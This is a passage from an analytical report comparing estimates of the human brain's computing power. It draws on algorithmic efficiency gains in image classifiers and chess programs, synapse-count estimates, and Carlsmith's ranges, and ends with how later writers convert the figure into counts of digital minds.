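AlexNet, which set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, uses 7.7e8 FLOPs to label a photograph. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compares it with 15 later networks. The table lists some of them, along with ResNet-152 and EfficientNet-B2. Accuracy is the share of photographs for which the right label is among five guesses. The last column applies the calculation from the LessWrong estimate to each network, multiplying its FLOPs per image by ten images a second and then by 307 to scale from V1 to the whole brain.

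| Network | Year | FLOPs per photograph | Accuracy, five guesses | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 7.7e8 | 79% | 2.4e12 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 2.0e9 | 88% | 6e12 |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 3.9e9 | 93% | 1.2e13 |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 1.1e10 | 94% | 3.4e13 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 1.4e8 | over 79% | 4e11 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 2019 | 3.9e8 | 93% | 1.2e12 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 2019 | 1.0e9 | 95% | 3e12 |

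EfficientNet-B0 is about as accurate as ResNet-50 but uses a tenth of the arithmetic. An estimate of the brain's compute based on a network with that accuracy would have been 1.2e13 FLOP/s in 2015 and 1.2e12 FLOP/s in 2019. Replacing ResNet-152 with EfficientNet-B2 lowers the estimate by a similar factor.

The arithmetic needed to match AlexNet fell by more than the table suggests, because the ShuffleNet listed there is more accurate than AlexNet. ShuffleNet's first guess is right for about 65% of photographs, while *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives 58% for AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown put the reduction at 18-fold over five years, presumably using a smaller version of ShuffleNet. That reduction would lower the whole-brain figure from 2.4e12 to about 1.3e11. At both standards, the arithmetic per photograph halved every 13 to 15 months.

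Newer networks don't always need fewer operations for the same accuracy. One of the MobileNetV4 networks, which Google researchers published in 2024 for use on phones, roughly matches EfficientNet-B2 in both accuracy and operation count. But its designers cared about speed on phone chips, and a chip can run one network faster than another that does less arithmetic. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that operation counts have stopped falling.

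Carlsmith's estimates also depend on the age of the network designs he used. The human-level factor of 100 in his middle case comes from BiT-L, a widened ResNet-152, which uses the older design that needs more arithmetic. If a newer design could match BiT-L with a tenth of the arithmetic, his middle estimate would fall tenfold, to between 1e14 and 1e15 FLOP/s.

### Running a network and training it

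A functional estimate is based on the compute needed to run a network, but much of the research on algorithmic efficiency measures training. Hernandez and Brown's main result is that the compute needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Most of that saving does not lower estimates of the brain's computing power.

Training compute is the number of passes through the training photographs multiplied by the compute for each photograph. AlexNet took 90 passes to reach its final accuracy, and EfficientNet-B0 matched it after 4. That cut training compute by a factor of 22, and B0's lower operation count cut it by another factor of two. GoogLeNet, a design earlier than B0, needed one-eleventh as many passes as AlexNet but did 2.6 times as much arithmetic on each photograph. It took less compute to train, but the extra arithmetic per photograph would have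 made a brain estimate based on it higher than one based on AlexNet.

The 44-fold figure also depends on how long AlexNet's designers kept training. The network had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 passes. If they had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold.

Developers can also use more compute in training so that a model needs less to run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, about 50 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The newer model does better on many standard tests with about a twentieth of the weights, so an estimate for the cortex based on it is about 20 times lower. But training Llama 3.1 8B took about twice as much compute as training GPT-3, and Cannell's objection about the amount of training text applies more strongly to it.

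Rates of progress differ widely between tasks. Hernandez and Brown give these figures for the training compute needed to reach a fixed standard:

| Task | Saving | Period | Time for the compute to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling photographs, AlexNet's standard | 44-fold | 2012 to 2019 | 16 months |
| Labelling photographs, ResNet-50's standard | 10-fold | 4 years | 17 months |
| Translation, standard of a 2014 system | 61-fold | 3 years | 6 months |
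| Translation, standard of Google's 2016 system | 9-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | 8-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2, a video game | 5-fold | 2 months | 25 days |

The rates for Go and Dota 2 are poor guides to what a whole field achieves over several years, because each comes from a single research group improving its own system over a short period. Part of the saving on Dota 2 also arose because the game had kept changing during the first, longer training run. Even the slower rates produce large savings over time. Over a decade, the compute for a task would fall about 130-fold if it halved every 17 months, and a millionfold if it halved every six months.

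The ninefold saving for Google's 2016 translation system would cut Drexler's training time from a couple of weeks to a day or two. It doesn't change his whole-brain figure, which comes from the computation needed to run the system.

### Moravec's check against Deep Blue

Moravec tested his estimate for the brain against IBM's chess machine Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. Deep Blue's specialised chips processed moves as fast as an ordinary computer running at 3 million MIPS would have, about a thirtieth of the 100 million MIPS he had estimated for the whole brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain could apply itself to a problem as strange as chess with an efficiency of a thirtieth, so he concluded that the match supported his estimate.

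Moravec's figure of 3 million MIPS for Deep Blue converts the work of its specialized chess chips into the equivalent for a general-purpose computer. He put the machine's own general-purpose power at only 1,000 MIPS, and IBM's *Deep Blue* page gives 11.38 billion FLOP/s. The chips did nearly all the computing, examining 200 million positions a second, so Moravec's figure allows an ordinary computer 15,000 instructions per position. He also noted that a universal machine may need ten or more times the resources of one built for a single task.

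Deep Blue won mostly by examining an enormous number of positions. Later programs are much better at choosing which positions to examine. The LessWrong post *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) tested how little compute a modern program needs. Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016, played 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and older programs, with limits on how many positions it could examine. The post measured its strength by Elo rating, which is calculated from game results. A player rated 200 points above another can expect to score about 76% against them. Stockfish fell to Kasparov's rating of 2850 at about 68 MIPS, roughly the speed of a good desktop computer from 1994.

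His follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), reports the rating for each number of positions examined per move. Selected rows are:

| Positions per move | Stockfish 8's rating |
|---|---|
| 17,500,000 | 3302 |
| 1,090,000 | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Kasparov's rating of 2850 falls between the third and fourth rows of the table, where Stockfish examines about 80,000 positions per move. In the roughly three minutes a tournament player has for each move, Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions, about 450,000 times as many.

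The follow-up moves the date at which an ordinary computer could have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997, but its own measurements suggest an earlier date. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 examines 6,200 positions a second with Stockfish 8, so it would examine 80,000 positions in 13 seconds. A participant in the chess-programming forum thread *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* likewise estimated that Stockfish 11, a later version, would be rated 2900 to 2950 on such a machine. Examining the 80,000 positions over the full three minutes would require only about 5 to 10 MIPS.

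Playing chess as well as Kasparov therefore takes somewhere between 5 and 70 MIPS, which is 40,000 to 600,000 times less than Moravec assumed. This range is rough because ratings from games between computers may not exactly match human ratings, and the uneven steps in the follow-up's measurements suggest errors of 50 points or more. But an error of 100 points would change the number of positions by only a factor of two or so, which is small compared with a gap of at least 40,000-fold.

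With 68 MIPS in place of 3 million, Moravec's argument implies that Kasparov used his brain with an efficiency of less than one in a million. This is possible, since by Moravec's own figures people do general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, an efficiency below one in 1e14. But if any efficiency between one in 30 and one in 1e14 is acceptable, Kasparov's defeat can't support one estimate of the brain over another. If Moravec's efficiency of one in 30 were right, the brain would need only about 2,000 MIPS, twice what he estimated for the retina alone.

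Moravec had said that his estimate assumed very efficient programs, and by that standard Deep Blue was too inefficient to be a fair comparison with Kasparov. But nobody had a better program in 1997, and in general a person making such an estimate can't tell how inefficient the best existing program is.

### Where the fall might stop

The theoretical minimum for a task is usually too low to be useful. A program that labels a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph has to read about 150,000 numbers. If it did one operation on each, it would use 1.5e5 FLOPs, nearly 7,000 times fewer than B2. Scaled up as before, that would give 5e8 FLOP/s for the whole brain, half of Moravec's figure for the retina. No one thinks one operation per number is enough to recognise a dog in a cluttered photograph, but nobody has proved how many are needed.

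Chess gives some evidence of a practical limit on how far better algorithms can reduce the compute a task needs. Halving the number of positions Stockfish examines from 17.5 million lowers its rating by only 14 points, while halving it from 8,500 lowers the rating by 335. A program that can examine only a few thousand positions misses things that it could not find by choosing those positions better. *Measuring hardware overhang* guesses that future programs will reduce the compute needed by less than a factor of 1,000, and strongly suspects that further gains on very slow machines would be small. It also reports that a chess program built around a neural network lost more strength on slow machines than Stockfish did, and needed about twice as much compute to reach a rating of 3000.

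Progress on other problems has been steadier. Hernandez and Brown report a test of commercial software for mixed-integer programming, which finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers. On the same hardware, the software's speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years, making it several hundred thousand times faster. The head of a company that sells such software designed the test and had a reason to want a large speedup, but this trend was measured over a period three times as long as the trend for image classifiers.

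If Christiano is right that the brain is nearly as efficient as possible at some tasks, the compute that programs need for those tasks will stop falling at about the brain's own level. Seeing is more likely to be such a task than chess. But progress would slow in the same way whether engineers had reached that limit or had run out of ideas.

### Whether the estimate is an upper bound

The number of operations a working program uses is an upper bound on the compute needed to do its task at the same accuracy. Later programs can lower this bound but not raise it. The whole-brain figure isn't necessarily an upper bound, because it also depends on the task share, the human-level factor and the scaling factor, and an error in any of them can make it too low.

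A program that uses less compute doesn't always justify a lower estimate for the brain. Suppose someone finds a way to label photographs with 1e7 FLOPs, a hundredth of what B2 uses. If the method would reduce the compute needed for all visual tasks by the same factor, the estimate for the brain should fall a hundredfold too. But the method might work only for labelling, perhaps by exploiting the fact that certain objects usually appear against certain backgrounds. The rest of vision would then need as much compute as before, and the new program would cover a smaller share of the visual cortex's work than B2 did. The formula gives a hundredfold fall in both cases unless its user also changes the task share, and no one has measured how much it should change.

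Efficiency gains in image classification are more likely than those in chess to carry over to other tasks. Much of the reduction in computation for chess comes from knowing which moves to ignore, which doesn't help with recognising faces. Hernandez and Brown attribute most of the progress in image classification since AlexNet to removing unnecessary connections, keeping the values inside the network in a steady range during training, letting signals skip layers, searching automatically for good designs, and choosing the right size of network. They describe these techniques as relatively independent of the task, but consider it an open question whether they would greatly reduce the computation needed for other problems, such as some reasoning tasks.

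Measured savings also leave out progress made before the first successful program exists. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up an early game-playing network until it matched AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go players in 2016, might have taken at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. The functional method gives no bound for a task until a machine can do it. The first such machine provides a definite bound, and tables like the ones above show only the later, smaller reductions.

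### Raising the standard

Demanding better performance raises the estimate. Between 2012 and 2021, the arithmetic needed to match AlexNet fell at least 18-fold, but the arithmetic used by the most accurate network rose about 3,400-fold, from AlexNet's 7.7e8 FLOPs per photograph to CoAtNet-7's 2.6e12. A whole-brain estimate based on the most accurate network available would therefore have risen from 2.4e12 to 8e15 FLOP/s. The estimate for the retina also rose because researchers set a harder task than detecting edges.

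The estimate also depends on whose performance the machine has to match. In the chess measurements, a rating of about 1900, which is good for a club player, takes a search of 4,300 positions per move, and Kasparov's rating takes nearly 20 times as many. A functional estimate based on "human-level" chess could therefore vary nearly 20-fold depending on the player chosen. The choice of person should matter less for seeing and hearing, because most healthy adults perform at about the same level.

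Gains in efficiency and gains in accuracy can be hard to tell apart. If a new network is more accurate and needs fewer operations, as B2 does compared with ResNet-152, the human-level factor should shrink along with the operation count. If it is more accurate but needs more operations, some of the extra computation may be necessary for the higher accuracy, and some may be waste that a later design will remove. An estimate is easier to interpret when it is given with the program, its year and the standard it met.

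### Forecasting with a moving target

Forecasts like Moravec's compare rising computer power with a fixed figure for the brain, and they can go wrong because better programs need less computing power. In 1998 he expected a $1,000 computer to reach 100 million MIPS by about 2030. Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS is five doublings below that, so at 18 months per doubling, a home computer would have matched Deep Blue in about 2022. But according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the program Shredder 9 was playing better than any human on an ordinary processor by 2005. The hardware forecast was reasonable, but better programs had cut the computing power needed to beat the best humans by far more than a factor of 30.

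Computers can take on a task much sooner if the compute it needs falls while they get faster. Suppose computers are 1,000 times too slow for some task and their speed per dollar doubles every two years. If nothing else changes, closing the gap takes about ten doublings, or 20 years. If better programs also halve the compute the task needs every 15 months, it takes less than eight years. Hernandez and Brown made a similar calculation for AI training. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and they estimated that efficiency improved 25-fold over the same years, for an effective increase of 7.5 million-fold. They described this calculation as more speculative than the rest of their work.

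A forecast that allows for better algorithms has to count each gain only once. An estimate based on a 2019 classifier already includes the gains up to 2019, so only later gains should lower it. The forecaster also has to decide whether programs for the brain's other tasks will improve as fast as those for labelling photographs, which attracted an unusual amount of research. Better algorithms also lower the computing power needed for a task only once someone has a program that does it. Judging by Stockfish's results, desktop computers were fast enough to play chess at Kasparov's level by about 1995, but ordinary chess programs didn't reach that level until about 2005, on much faster machines.

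## Comparison with estimates from synapse counts

A functional estimate falls whenever someone writes a more efficient program, but the mechanistic estimate doesn't, because it comes from counting synapses and spikes. This makes the mechanistic estimate a useful check on the functional one, as long as the two don't share too many assumptions.

### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith multiplies three ranges:

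1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike = 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s

The spike rate is an average over the whole brain, estimated mainly from the brain's energy use. In 2003 Peter Lennie estimated that neurons in the cortex fire 0.16 times a second on average. He calculated that firing 1.8 times a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Many recordings show higher rates, but electrodes may tend to pick up the most active cells.

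The low figure is one FLOP per spike because a spike either arrives or doesn't, so a program only has to add the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. The high figure of 100 FLOPs includes the 40 that Sarpeshkar allows for the way a spike's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds, plus a margin for complications that Carlsmith may have missed.

A program also has to work out when each neuron fires. For 1e11 neurons, a very simple model that needs 100 FLOP/s per neuron takes 1e13 FLOP/s in total, while the Hodgkin-Huxley model, at 1e6 FLOP/s per neuron, takes 1e17. For learning, Carlsmith allows up to another 100 FLOPs per spike. Because he rounds heavily, these additions keep the total within the range. He guesses that other signals, such as chemicals that spread through the space between cells, add little.

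Carlsmith describes his low and high values as "neither principled nor fully independent". He started from one FLOP per spike and then considered what a margin of 10 to 100 times would cover.

The range could be too low, since a program that updated every synapse once a millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would need at least 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s. It could also be too high, because counting neurons and synapses may count parts that work together on one operation. Carlsmith cites evidence that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons varies in only about ten independent ways. Counting parts would also give too high a figure for the V100 chip. An engineer who didn't understand the chip and allowed one FLOP for each of its 2e10 transistors at each of its 1e9 clock ticks a second would get 2e19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what it can do.

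### The estimates side by side

The table compares the functional estimates for the whole brain with the mechanistic range. It includes another estimate by Kurzweil, from 2012. He divided the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, into small groups of neurons that he called pattern recognisers. He estimated that imitating one recogniser takes 3,000 calculations per cycle at 100 cycles a second, or 3e5 calculations per second. His total of 1e14 calculations per second implies about 3e8 recognisers.

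| Matched task | Source | Whole brain, FLOP/s | Compared with 1e13 to 1e17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting edges and motion | Moravec, 1988 and 1998 | 1e13, then 1e14 | inside |
| Detecting edges | Merkle, 1989 | 1e12 to 1e14 | partly below |
| Predicting spikes, salamander retina | Carlsmith | 1e16 to 1e19 | partly above |
| Predicting spikes, primate retina | Carlsmith | 1e17 to 1e20 | above, except the lowest value |
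| Locating sounds | Kurzweil, 2005 | 1e14 | inside |
| Learning to blink at a tone | Kurzweil, 2005 | 1e15 | inside |
| Recognising patterns | Kurzweil, 2012 | 1e14 | inside |
| Labelling photographs, EfficientNet-B2 | Carlsmith | 1e13 to 3e17 | nearly the same range |
| Labelling photographs, CoAtNet-7 | LessWrong post | 8e15 | inside |
| Labelling photographs, Inception | Drexler | 1e13 | at the bottom |
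| Transcribing speech | Drexler | 1e12 | below |
| Translating text | Drexler | 1e13 | at the bottom |
| Using language, GPT-3 | Byrnes's and Cannell's figures | 1e13 to 3e13, cortex only | inside, near the bottom |
| Producing text at speaking speed | calculated for this report | 5e11 to 3e14, cortex only | partly below |

All fourteen entries except Drexler's estimate from speech overlap the mechanistic range, at least at one end. Only the estimates from networks that predict the retina's spikes lie mostly above it.

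### Whether the overlap is evidence

Kurzweil took the closeness of his two 2005 functional estimates, 1e14 and 1e15 calculations a second, as support for the method. But they were 20 to 200 times lower than his 1999 estimate for the whole brain, 2e16, which he got by multiplying 1e14 connections by 200 calculations a second. The functional estimates agree better with synapse counts today mainly because Carlsmith uses a much lower spike rate. At 0.1 to 1 spikes a second and one FLOP per spike, Kurzweil's 1e14 connections need only 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s.

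Merkle's two methods also disagreed. He assumed 1e15 synapses, each handling 10 impulses a second, for a total of 1e16 operations per second. That is 100 to 10,000 times his estimate from the retina. According to Carlsmith, published estimates based on synapse counts range from about 1e12 to 1e17 operations per second, mostly because people assumed different numbers of synapses and spike rates. Anyone with a functional estimate could therefore find a published synapse-based estimate that agreed with it.

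Moravec checked his estimate against the brain's memory. He assumed that each of the brain's 1e14 synapses stores one byte, for a total of 100 million megabytes. By his rule of one megabyte for each MIPS, a machine with that much memory would run at 100 million MIPS, the same as his estimate from the retina.

Moravec conceded that the ratio might reflect what computer buyers prefer. A machine with one megabyte per MIPS takes about a second to run through its whole memory, which suits a human user, while a machine with much more memory for its speed feels slow. He also noted that the ratio varies with the machine's job. An RTX 5090 graphics card does about 3,000 FLOP/s for each byte of memory, so using that card in the same argument would give the brain 3e17 FLOP/s. The assumption of one byte per synapse is uncertain too. Carlsmith lists estimates from a quarter of a bit to about five bits,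 which would lower Moravec's memory-based figure to between 3e12 and 6e13.

Moravec's memory check is also a form of synapse count. One megabyte per MIPS is one instruction per second for each byte, which at one byte per synapse is one instruction per second for each synapse. Carlsmith's formula gives the same 1e14 with 1e14 synapses, one spike per second and one FLOP per spike. The check therefore shows little more than that Moravec's retina estimate falls near the low end of the mechanistic range.

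The two methods also share an input, the number of neurons in the brain. Kurzweil's cerebellum estimate and the CoAtNet-7 estimate both scale up by this number, and synapse counts usually multiply it by 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. If the neuron count doubled, both kinds of estimate would double and agree just as well, so we can't use their agreement to check the count.

Even Carlsmith's two sets of estimates share a source. Dario Amodei suggested to him both the assumption of one FLOP per spike and the comparison between image classifiers and V1, and Amodei's argument about V1 drew partly on Drexler's work. Carlsmith also warns that his way of finding experts may have favoured people who expect low numbers.

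The ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap. The top of Carlsmith's estimate from image classifiers is 30,000 times the bottom. His functional estimates as a whole run from 1e12 to 1e20, and any range as wide as the image-classifier one within those limits would overlap the synapse-count range of 1e13 to 1e17.

People who make functional estimates also discard some of the tasks that would give very different answers. Carlsmith had a good reason to leave out arithmetic, but doing so also removed some absurdly low estimates from the comparison. The overlap is still some evidence, because the calculation could have given 1e9 or 1e25 for a program that locates sounds or labels photographs. None of these programs gives such a result, which makes an enormous error in either method less likely, but the overlap can't distinguish between 1e14 and 1e16.

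### Comparing the methods inside one region

The table applies both methods to each of three regions, which removes the scaling factor and its uncertainty. The figures for V1 and the language network use Carlsmith's spike rates and FLOPs per spike. The V1 figures also use 1,000 to 10,000 synapses for each of V1's 2.8e8 to 2.9e9 neurons.

| Region | Synapses | From synapses, FLOP/s | From machines, FLOP/s |
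|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 1e9 | 1e10 | 1e9 (edges and motion), 1e13 to 1e14 (predicting spikes) |
| V1 | 3e11 to 3e13 | 3e10 to 3e15 | 1e10 (EfficientNet-B2), 3e13 (CoAtNet-7) |
| Language network, if 1% of the cortex | 1.6e11 to 7.5e11 | 2e10 to 8e13 | 5e10 to 3e12 (language models at speaking speed) |

The synapse-based figure for the retina comes from Sarpeshkar. He assumed at least one multiplication per synapse, 12 times a second, which gives 1.2e10 FLOP/s for 1e9 synapses. He used a fixed rate instead of counting spikes, which suits the retina because many of its cells signal continuously.

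Sarpeshkar's estimate is about ten times Moravec's and at least 1,000 times lower than those from the networks that predict spikes. The estimates differ in the amount of computation per synapse. Moravec's program does one instruction per synapse per second, and Sarpeshkar allows 12. The salamander network does 1e4 FLOPs per synapse per second, or 100 at each of its 100 steps per second. The primate network does 1e5, or about 80 at each of its 1,200 steps per second.

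The networks' arithmetic per step is therefore close to the most that Carlsmith allows for a spike. A synapse-based estimate would give roughly the same totals if it assumed that every retinal synapse updates at every step, at 100 FLOPs per update. But those are the most generous assumptions available, and the count of 1e9 synapses is doubtful.

The synapse-based range for V1 is so wide that almost any functional estimate would fall within it, and it therefore barely tests the functional method. An estimate falls within the range if it multiplies EfficientNet-B2's 1e10 FLOP/s by anything from 3 to 300,000 to allow for the network's lower accuracy and the work in V1 that it doesn't do. Carlsmith's low, middle and high guesses amount to multiplying by about 30, 3,000 and 100,000, so all three fit.

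A count for V1 alone is more informative. With 1e9 neurons, 1,000 synapses each and Lennie's rate of 0.16 spikes a second, V1's synapses receive 1.6e11 spikes a second. CoAtNet-7 uses about 160 times as many FLOPs to label ten photographs a second. If one FLOP is enough to model each spike, a network that only labels photographs does far more arithmetic than the whole of V1. The network may be inefficient, or labelling may depend on much more of the brain than V1. The count may also be too low, because V1 has more synapses or each spike takes more than one FLOP to model.

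Language models fall within the range for the language network, but they do more arithmetic per connection than the brain does in Carlsmith's simplest model. At speaking speed, a language model does about 6.6 FLOPs per second for each weight. In Carlsmith's model, a synapse that receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second needs 0.1 to 1 FLOPs per second. A language model with one weight for every synapse in the network would therefore do about 7 to 70 times as much arithmetic as the network does in Carlsmith's model.

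Both methods estimate an amount of compute that is enough for the task, so their estimates can differ without either being wrong. A complete artificial retina that ran on less than 1e10 FLOP/s would show that Sarpeshkar's count is more than the retina's work requires, but one that used more wouldn't show that his count is too low.

### How Carlsmith weighs the two methods

Carlsmith gives the functional method less weight because he doesn't know how much compute it would take to reproduce a region's work completely, what else the visual cortex does, or how closely the rest of the brain resembles the retina. The mechanistic method is also uncertain, because nobody knows which details of neurons and synapses a program has to copy. Still, several of the experts he consulted thought 1e13 to 1e17 plausible, while others were more sceptical. He found the arguments that this range is too high stronger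 than those that it is too low.

He concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He put the chance that it would take more than 1e21 FLOP/s at less than 10%, partly because the brain runs on only about 20 watts and physics sets a minimum energy for some kinds of computation. The midpoint of his mechanistic range, in orders of magnitude, is also 1e15, so the functional estimates seem to have changed his answer very little. He did treat the visual cortex as weak evidence that the range isn't much too low, and the retinal networks as even weaker evidence for higher numbers.

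This ranking is reasonable for the cortex, where nobody knows everything a region does. It is less obviously right for the retina, because researchers know its function well and can check a working model against its real output. A small network that predicted the retina's spikes in all conditions would be better evidence than any synapse count, because it would show directly that the compute it uses is enough.

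### How later writers use the figure

Ajeya Cotra drew on Carlsmith's analysis in her work on training. If a forecaster uses the compute a brain performs in 30 years (about 1e9 seconds) as a guide to training, the result is proportional to the figure chosen for the brain's FLOP/s. A figure of 1e15 FLOP/s gives 1e24 FLOPs, and the ends of the mechanistic range give 1e22 and 1e26.

Others use an estimate of the brain's computing power to convert the computing power of chips into a number of minds. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) takes 1e16 FLOP/s as one "brain-equivalent", from a range of 1e15 to 1e17, and estimates that the world's data centres ran 2e21 to 1e22 FLOP/s of machine-learning work in 2024. That equals 200,000 to 1 million brains at 1e16 FLOP/s each, or ten times as many at Carlsmith's 1e15. Sharma describes the unit as a rough yardstick and doesn't claim that 1e16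 FLOP/s would reproduce a mind.

Sharma projects 1e7 to 1e8 brain-equivalents by 2030, and the paper's stated inputs give about 2.5e22 FLOP/s. That is 2.5 million brains at 1e16 FLOP/s per brain, the figure the paper adopts, and 25 million at 1e15. The projection therefore fits the lower figure better.

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) estimates how many AI systems will have traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and flexible intelligence. One of his two approaches projects the total computing power of AI chips and converts a share of it into individuals. He names Carlsmith among earlier writers who estimated the scale of digital minds by counting basic operations. He notes that counting operations avoids deciding what counts as one individual, but still requires deciding what a given number of operations means.

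Carlsmith's figure is uncertain. A supply of 1e23 FLOP/s would run 100 million minds at 1e15 FLOP/s each, 10 billion at 1e13, or 1 million at 1e17. A digital mind in Shiller's sense also doesn't have to match a human brain. A virtual friend that ran on a language model at speaking speed might need 1e12 FLOP/s or less, and the same supply would run 100 billion of those. Shiller expects hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s, and thinks demand is more likely than compute to limit their number.

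Some people think 1e15 FLOP/s is far too low. Eric Jonas, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, thought computation in the dendrites could conceivably raise the requirement by one to five orders of magnitude over a simple model. The network that predicts a detailed simulation of one cortical cell uses about 1e10 FLOP/s, so one for every neuron in the brain would take 1e21. Byrnes, however, considers 1e14 a generous upper limit.

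Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest, estimate that the brain performs 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s. They think it 80% likely that a machine able to do nearly all human work will need roughly 1e16 to 1e25 FLOP/s, which is within four orders of magnitude of their brain estimate. Carlsmith's estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s is below this range.

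The disagreement makes a large difference to the estimated cost of such a machine. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 16% chance that running one will cost less than $25 an hour by 2043, if the software exists. An RTX 5090 provides about 1e14 FLOP/s for $2,000, or about five cents an hour over five years of constant use. Counting only the price of the cards and assuming they always run at peak speed, 1e15 FLOP/s costs about 50 cents an hour and 1e20 costs about $46,000 an hour. At that rate, $25 an hour buys about 5e16 FLOP/s. This is within Carlsmith's mechanistic range, so accepting his range isn't enough to determine whether today's cards would be cheap enough.
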